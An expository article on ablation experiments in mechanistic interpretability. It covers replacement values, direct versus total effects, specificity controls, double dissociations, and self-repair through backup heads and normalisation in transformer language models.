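# Single ablations and converging evidence for what a model component does

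## Ablation and the claims it is used to support

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. One of its most common experiments is ablation, in which a researcher disables one part of a trained network, runs the network again and measures what changes. If performance on some task falls, the researcher often concludes that the disabled part carries out a particular function in that task, such as copying a name or retrieving a fact. The fall in performance shows that the part matters, but a single ablation usually does not show whether the part carries out that particular function.

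### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for every token so far, combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and outputs the result at that position. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe heads as mainly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

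Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the stream therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added:

final vector = token vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The model then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. A normalisation step just before the multiplication rescales the whole vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that if one holds that scale fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from the separate parts of the network. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head adds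 to a prediction. A component here means any head, layer, neuron, or direction in the space of activations on which a researcher can intervene separately.

The induction head, a well-studied component, continues patterns from earlier in the sequence. Given A B C A B, it attends to the C that followed the first B and raises the logit for another C. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each position about the token before it and so marks C as the token that came after B.

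### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value while the rest of the network runs as usual. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues (2019) with introducing the method for attention heads. They ablated the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance.

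The choice of the uninformative value matters. Zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. A head might output much the same large vector on every input, and later layers might depend on that vector. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over some set of inputs, which keeps whatever is constant in the output and removes what varies with the input. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

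Mean and resample ablation can give different results. If a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never produces, so mean ablation puts the network in a state that does not occur in normal use. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1, measures the effect each time, and averages the effects. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled option for this reason. It is also noisy, and they averaged over replacement values from 15 other prompts for each measurement.

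Activation patching uses the same operation, but the replacement activity is chosen more deliberately. The researcher copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another, where the two inputs differ in a controlled way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying activity from the Italy prompt into the France prompt moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect information they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers also patch from an intact run into a corrupted one to see whether the missing behaviour comes back.

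In all of these experiments the result is a difference between two runs. Barez and colleagues write it as

effect = M(original run) − M(run with the component's activity replaced)

where M is a measure of performance chosen by the researcher, often the logit of the correct token or its lead over a wrong one.

### Direct and total effect

Removing a component can change the output in two ways. Its own contribution to the logit disappears, and later components may change what they add because they now receive a different residual stream. The direct effect is the change from losing the component's own contribution, with everything else held at its original value. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes the changes in later components.

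Suppose the model has read A B C A B, and the logit for C is 9. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Earlier components | Induction head | Later components | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Head set to zero, later components held fixed | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Head set to zero, later components free to respond | 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The direct effect of the ablation is −2 and the total effect is −0.5. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a loss of 2 divides the odds of C against any unchanged rival token by about 7.4, while a loss of 0.5 divides them by about 1.6. In this example, later components make up for most of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Someone who looked only at the total effect would think the head was minor.

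A component can also have a large total effect but no direct effect. The previous-token head adds its output at the position of C, while the model makes its prediction at the last position in the sequence, so the head's direct effect on the logit is zero. But if it is removed, the induction head can no longer find C. The induction head's contribution of 2 disappears, and if no later component responds, the total effect is −2. So neither the direct effect nor the total effect alone describes a component's place in the computation.

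### Claims of increasing strength

A researcher who has found a candidate induction head could make several claims about it. The weakest is that the head's activity correlates with the behaviour, meaning that the head is strongly active on repeated sequences and the model predicts those sequences well. This could be true even if the head plays no part in the prediction.

A slightly stronger claim is that the head carries readable information. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some variable from the component's activity, here perhaps the identity of the token that followed the earlier B. If the probe succeeds, the variable is decodable. Quirke (2026) cautions in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that decodability shows that information is available at a site, but not whether the model uses it. Models can encode grammatical properties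 of a sentence even when their training task does not require them.

The third claim is that intervening on the head changes the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this claim on a different level from the first two, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of associations in observed data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the level above. One of the paper's examples is refusal, the tendency of a chat model to turn down harmful requests. If replacing the activity at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold up against new attempts to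 get round it.

Fourth, the effect may be specific. A head whose removal damages performance on repeated sequences, arithmetic and spelling alike is a poor candidate for an induction head, however large the damage. Quirke scores a head by the damage its removal does to the target task minus the greatest damage it does to any other task. In a screen of three models on six families of prompts, this method found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations. In two others the damage extended to other tasks, and the remaining three failed the test outright. Barez and colleagues instead divide the effect on the target by the summed effects on the target and a set of control tasks. This ratio depends heavily on the set of controls, and a specificity score means little without the list of tasks used to compute it. A head with an effect of 2 on its target and 0.5 on each of four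 controls scores 0.5, but with ten such controls the same head scores about 0.29.

The strongest claim is that the head performs a specific operation, finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. This is the only one of the five claims that describes what the head computes, which is usually what people want to know.

The tests are ordered by strength, and a component that passes one may fail the next. A component that passes a later test may also fail an earlier one. For example, a head might strongly affect the output while storing its information in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

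### Causal relevance and causal role

Ablation is valued because it can support more than the first two claims. Unlike probing, which only observes a network, ablation intervenes on it, and an intervention can show that an appealing explanation is wrong. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a single neuron in a text-prediction network that tracked the sentiment of a passage. When Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely declined. McGrath and colleagues write that Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggested ablation as a gold standard of evidence for the field.

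Leavitt and Morcos themselves are more guarded. They grade a series of hypotheses about neurons that respond selectively to some feature. The hypothesis that ablating such neurons should lower accuracy gets the grade "average". It addresses causation, and an experiment could refute it, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall or on which images. In their "strong" version, ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. They also name a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and give the result that would favour it. They add a limitation that no refinement of the prediction removes. Ablation disables a neuron in a network that developed with that neuron present, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn such neurons at all.

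The gap between their two grades is close to the distinction between causal relevance and causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where it is one of five principles for reasoning about mechanisms. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation by which it contributes to the behaviour. A single ablation gives direct evidence only about relevance.

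Suppose that zeroing a head lowers the logit for C by 2. The head might copy C to the output. It might be a previous-token head that supplies information another head needs to find C. Or it might add the same vector on every input, and later layers malfunction without that vector, in which case the head has nothing to do with repetition. Any of these would explain the drop, so the ablation alone can't distinguish them, but further experiments could. If the head copies C, it should have a large direct effect on the logit, and if it is a previous-token head, it should have none. If it adds a constant vector, mean ablation should do almost no harm, since the mean preserves that vector. But a researcher would think to run these experiments only after writing down the alternatives.

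Neuroscientists have had the same problem with living brains. Hu and colleagues describe work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted song immediately, while permanently damaging that region caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the immediate disruption was poor evidence of what the region itself did.

Neural networks have this problem too. A researcher can read every parameter and repeat any intervention at will, which makes the experiments far cleaner than anything possible in a brain but does not supply the missing description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we can write out every multiplication it performs. We lack a simpler account that a person can follow and that stays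 faithful to those facts when someone intervenes on the network. A claim about a head's role is part of such an account.

### Four properties that support a claim about role

An account of this kind needs support from several experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence for a circuit (a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour) as a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Sharkey and colleagues likewise treat any description of a component as a hypothesis that researchers can test by predicting the results of new interventions or by building a substitute part by hand. Work on self-repair raises the separate question of whether other components can do the same job. Hu and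 colleagues distinguish the roles of single components from the way those roles fit together.

These separate lines of work suggest four properties. An operation is specifiable if a researcher can describe what the component computes precisely enough to simulate or replace it. A claim yields held-out predictions if it correctly predicts results on inputs, models or interventions that researchers did not use to form it. A component is non-replaceable, under stated conditions, if no other component does the same job or takes it over when the component is removed. Components compose if one uses the output of another in the way the claimed mechanism requires. For example, an induction head must use what the previous-token head has added at the position of C.

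## What one ablation measures, and the controls it needs

An ablation that picks out the wrong component, or exaggerates its importance, undermines every later test of what the component does. Anyone ablating a head must decide where in the computation to intervene, what to replace the head's output with, how to measure performance, and what to compare the result with. A poor decision on any of these can change the conclusion.

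### Where the intervention acts

Each head first computes a short vector. The attention block joins the vectors from all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, to get the vector that goes into the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as a sum with a switch for each head:

block output = ξ₁h₁W₁ + ξ₂h₂W₂ + … + ξₙhₙWₙ

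Here hᵢ is the short vector from head i, and Wᵢ is the slice of the output projection that acts on it. The switch ξᵢ is normally 1. Setting it to 0 removes that head's term and leaves the others unchanged.

A programmer can easily get this wrong by letting the block finish and then zeroing a head-sized slice of its output, because the projection has already mixed the heads together. Suppose a layer has two heads that output the single numbers 2 and 3, and the projection returns their sum followed by the first number minus the second. The block returns (5, −1). Correctly removing the first head gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first position of the output instead gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

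Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing ablation program and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads with the faulty method and then with the correct one. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two lists of five heads drawn at random would also fail to overlap about 84% of the time, so the faulty method identified the top five heads no better than guessing. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the two lists again did not overlap.

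The token positions at which a component is ablated also matter. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* ablates a head at every token. When Li and Janson (2024) use zero ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, they do not ablate at the marker that begins every prompt. A component's output there is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the input. But heads may attend to that marker when nothing in the text is relevant to them, and zeroing the output there would disturb those heads needlessly.

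### What replaces the output

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes zero ablation as a clear test of necessity. But zeroing a head also removes its average output, which mean ablation keeps and later layers may depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, still uses zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary when tested by complete removal.

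Zero and mean ablation give similar results when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from the two methods in seven models, each time ablating the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, where average activations were tiny. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%.

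The two methods can also give opposite results. A hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drove the feature, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. For another feature in the same layer, ablating head 6 cut activity by about 30% under both methods.

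This was one layer of one model, and the hobbyist did not try resample ablation. The result has two possible explanations. The head never outputs exactly zero in normal use, so the 57% drop may come from disturbing the network rather than from removing the head's contribution. Alternatively, the head may drive the feature, and mean ablation may have failed to show it. The mean came from the same prompts as the test, all of which contained a repetition, so if head 3 adds much the same signal whenever something repeats, mean ablation leaves that signal in place and the feature stays active. Averaging over ordinary text would dilute the signal and help to separate the two explanations. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) did this, averaging over 1,024 documents from a general collection.

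Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement value by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. A replacement deletes the information that the component carried about the input, which is the harm a researcher wants to measure. It may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, a model might rely entirely on one component to choose between two answers. If the replacement only deletes the component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the replacement comes from an input with the other answer, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

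Optimal ablation, their proposed method, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for a*, the constant that does the least expected damage. In principle, no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. Resample ablation, for example, inserts a random value, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by each possible value, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of a* to spoofing.

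Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They also tested what they call counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, the replacement is less likely to disrupt later layers, and they think this may be the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompts exist.

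| Replacement | Average damage per component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. So on this task, most of the damage that the usual methods record comes from the choice of replacement value. Replacing a neuron's value with its mean can also put the network in an abnormal state. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value, so changing one alone almost always creates a combination that never otherwise occurs.

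Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. Some components may have no neutral value, and Li and Janson acknowledge that a tuned constant might activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. Because the constant is fitted to the task, it can also preserve whatever the task's prompts have in common, as a mean over those prompts can. A head that signalled "a name comes next" on every prompt might look unimportant, because a constant could supply the same signal.

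### Which measure to read

Accuracy measures only how often the model's top choice is right. If the model always fails a task, accuracy cannot fall further (a floor effect). If it nearly always succeeds, its confidence can drop a good deal before accuracy changes (a ceiling effect). Huang encountered both effects with GPT-2 small, which scored 0% on sums of two numbers up to 20 and 99.5% on the copying task.

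Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and defined a head's effect as the fall in log-probability when that head was ablated. The intact model averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. It was almost always right but not very confident, so ablating a head could lower the probability considerably without changing the model's top choice.

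Log-probability can still change when a model already fails a task, but the change is harder to interpret. The model averaged −7.44 nats on the sums, a probability of about 0.06%. At that level it is not doing addition, so an ablation that lowers the figure further has not damaged an ability to add. Results on the sums can show that an ablation disturbed the model's predictions generally, but not that it spared some other skill.

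Better test problems can also help. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps matter in a model's written reasoning, used 32 problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, so that accuracy could rise or fall.

Researchers also choose whether to compare the ablated model's predictions with the right answers or, as Li and Janson do, with the intact model's predictions. If a component changes many of the model's answers without making them better or worse on average, removing it would leave accuracy unchanged, but many predictions would differ from the intact model's.

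### What to compare the effect with

Removing almost any part of a network may do some harm. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but ablating randomly chosen units the same way also lowered it by 5.82%. The random units are a matched control, meaning that the same intervention is applied to comparable parts that should not matter if the claim is true.

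Huang ranked the heads by their effect on half of the 200 copying examples, took the top five, and measured their effect on the other half, because the top scores in any ranking are partly luck. The ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the halves. Huang compared the five heads with two controls. One was 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model. The other was 1,000 draws from the same layers as the chosen heads, excluding the chosen heads. The second control was needed because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows.

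| Average effect of ablating one head, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

An effect of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the right word by about 0.66. In GPT-2 small, no draw from either control had an effect this large, so p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

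But these controls are fairly easy to beat, because most heads hardly matter to the task. Beating them shows that the chosen heads matter, but not whether they matter for copying in particular. To test that, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating the heads on the sums from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablating the same heads had also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.273 nats. Nearly 8% of random groups had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The advantage over both controls remained, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

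The evidence that these heads are specific to copying in GPT-2 small is therefore weak. The five heads chosen in DistilGPT2, however, passed the same test, with a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001. Huang does not claim that the heads carry out induction, and three of the five in GPT-2 small cannot be induction heads of the kind described earlier, because they are in the first layer and no previous-token head can have acted before them. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from the replacement value.

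Controls can't always be matched by layer. *Thought Anchors* ablated 128, 256 or 512 heads with a distinctive pattern of attention, most common in late layers, and took the same number of control heads from each layer as it had ablated there. With 512 heads, the chosen group made up more than half of some layers, which left too few other heads to use as controls. In a layer where it made up 60%, for example, only 40% of the heads would be left, so a third of the control heads would have to come from the chosen group.

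A harder control is a set of components that matter just as much, but for a different task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies this control to whole circuits, across six tasks and five models. For each task, it compares the accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is ablated with the average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated. Circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers generally did more damage than random sets matched for size and type of component. But with one method of finding circuits, the gap in accuracy loss between a task's own circuit and the others was only 0.7 percentage points, and with a second method it was 5.4. Circuits for different tasks shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 of them MLP layers.

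Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Under the first method, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for a single example. The equivalent figure for circuits of heads and MLP layers was 88.6%. So how specific an ablation looks depends partly on the size of the parts a researcher removes.

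### Selective damage

Even if an ablation has none of these faults and damages one task much more than others, it does not show what the component computes. Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation study can be represented with only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the component is intact. The five heads in Llama-3.1-8B come close to meeting both conditions, since zeroing them lowered performance by 40.6% on GSM8K and 60.2% on arithmetic, but only 1.0% on general benchmarks. These results alone do not justify calling them mathematics heads, because they don't identify what the heads compute.

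Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when an injury impairs one ability and spares another. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 warning that this might mean only that one task is more vulnerable than the other. Davies also describes Karl Lashley's earlier experiments on rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed the rats' ability to run a complex maze, while their habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. The complex maze needed more of the cortex, not a particular region devoted to it. GSM8K could similarly need more of a model than other benchmarks do. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K by 6.0% on average, more than on any of seven other benchmarks, although the figure varied widely between draws.

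Teuber's remedy was the double dissociation, in which a second injury at a different site produces the reverse pattern. For instance, damage to Broca's area in the brain impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. The relative difficulty of the two tasks cannot explain both results, because the harder task should be more impaired in both cases.

Language models show the same pattern. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task and measured the effect on another. Without the neurons important for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but reasoned largely as before. Without those important for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results, so the effects are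 less likely to be an artefact of the replacement value.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* looked for a double dissociation between heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy concepts, but its results were less clear. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads did not affect the model's ability to supply synonyms, but its accuracy on that task was already low, so a floor effect may be involved. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating the concept-copying heads also impaired the copying of nonsense tokens, which a double dissociation would have left intact.

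Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone inferring the structure of the digestive system from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns and another the reverse, yet the same system digests both foods, apart from a few small chemical steps. Chater also shows that a double dissociation can occur even when neither task has any parts of its own. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. The dissociation arises entirely from the different ways of compensating for an injury. A network whose remaining components compensate for an ablation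 could produce the same pattern.

Simulated networks can show double dissociations without having separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, trained a network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones and made better use of the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damage to these connections mainly affected concrete words, and damage to the feed-forward connections mainly affected abstract words, though the network had no separate module for either. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argue that they are the two tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages a network in enough ways, some of the results will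 favour one task and some the other by chance. This is a particular danger in interpretability, where researchers can easily screen thousands of components.

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate modules, but replies that data never entail an explanatory theory. On this view, a double dissociation supports separate modules if they explain it better than the alternatives do. The objections are rival explanations that further experiments can test, and the evidence gets stronger as researchers rule them out. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) recommend looking for a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which performance on the two tasks moves together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. This pattern does imply at least two underlying processes, but does not identify them.

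### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Researchers can check a method by applying it to a machine whose workings they already know. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* did this with a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and recorded whether each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, still drew its first frame.

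| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the actual total.) A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that the 186 included *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. One of each would make a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and no part of the processor is devoted to any game. They think findings about which transistors matter for a given game are unlikely to generalise to other games.

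This was a crude ablation by the standards discussed above. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it permanently on, which can send false signals to the rest of the chip, and their measure was all or nothing. A gentler intervention and a finer measure might have changed the counts, but the results would still have been about games, whereas the transistors' roles involve operations such as addition.

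Jonas and Kording think lesioning the processor would have been more informative if they had controlled the code it ran, for example by making it repeat a single mathematical operation. They add that the most obvious help would have been a better theory, because someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

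## Compensation, redundancy and whether a component can be replaced

Even a correctly performed ablation can understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for part of what was removed. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small on a simple sentence-completion task.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles the kind of prompt that Li and Janson later used. In these prompts, two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. If John is the giver, the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Three heads in the later layers attend to that name and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. To check the copying, they simulated what each head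 would output if it attended perfectly to a name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Ablating these three name mover heads does not ruin the model's performance, because other heads that normally do little to move the name start copying it. Wang and colleagues called these backup name mover heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. With all three name movers ablated, the lead of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone judging by the total effect alone would think that the name movers supply about a tenth of the lead.

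McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole attention layers rather than single heads. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Some of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

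Networks can develop self-repair without dropout, as McGrath and colleagues' model did. Dropout disables random parts of a network at each training step, which favors networks with spare components, and Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused self-repair.

### Measuring self-repair

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined self-repair as

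self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Resample ablation usually reduces that contribution to about zero, so the change in direct effect is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for such a head means that later components made the damage worse, probably because they depend on the head's output.

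Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families and sizes, but on average it was partial. It varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. Some heads with sizeable direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect on a token and the loss from ablation. Because of this variation, a fixed correction, such as doubling every total effect, could not compensate for self-repair.

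Rushing and Nanda nevertheless think that most circuit research can still work despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out after partial repair. The risk of overlooking a component is greater when its importance is borderline, or on narrow tasks where the repair happens to be complete. They have also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

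### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. The normalisation step just before the logits divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new factor, S′, is smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no components after it, the new logit is S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and the change in direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

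change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the old logit is 15, and the direct effect changes by −0.5. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 rather than −0.5, and the difference, 0.29, is the self-repair.

Most of this repair does not help the model choose the right token, because normalisation enlarges the rival logits too. If the head contributes nothing to a rival token's logit of 12, that logit rises to 12.24 while the correct token's logit falls to 14.79. The correct token's lead shrinks from 3 to 2.55, a loss of 0.45. The self-repair is therefore 0.29 measured on the correct logit but 0.05 measured on the lead.

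The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was greater than 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for perhaps 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough, as some tokens gave such extreme percentages that they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging.

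A researcher can remove this kind of repair by holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of the importance they had gained when the name movers were ablated. So normalisation is not the main reason those heads become more important.

### Taking over a job or ceasing to oppose it

The MLP layers that lowered the top logit less after an ablation differ from the backup heads. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one stops subtracting. The logit falls by 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although nothing has taken over the early component's job. In this case 0.3 is a reasonable measure of what the early component was adding to the output, and the direct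 effect of 1 overstates it. But if the later component had been inactive and began adding 0.7 after the ablation, the total effect of 0.3 would understate the early component's contribution.

Both cases have the same direct effect and the same total effect. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the later component was doing before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda did this for individual neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On most of the tokens they examined, the neuron responsible for the most repair had been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

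Later layers often seem to oppose earlier ones, even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added a vector in a similar direction to the missing one, especially in early layers.

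This looks like a source of self-repair, though Patrawala and colleagues caution that such large changes put the model in states it never normally enters. It cannot be the only source, because the two families without the pattern were Phi and GPT-2, and backup heads were first found in GPT-2 small.

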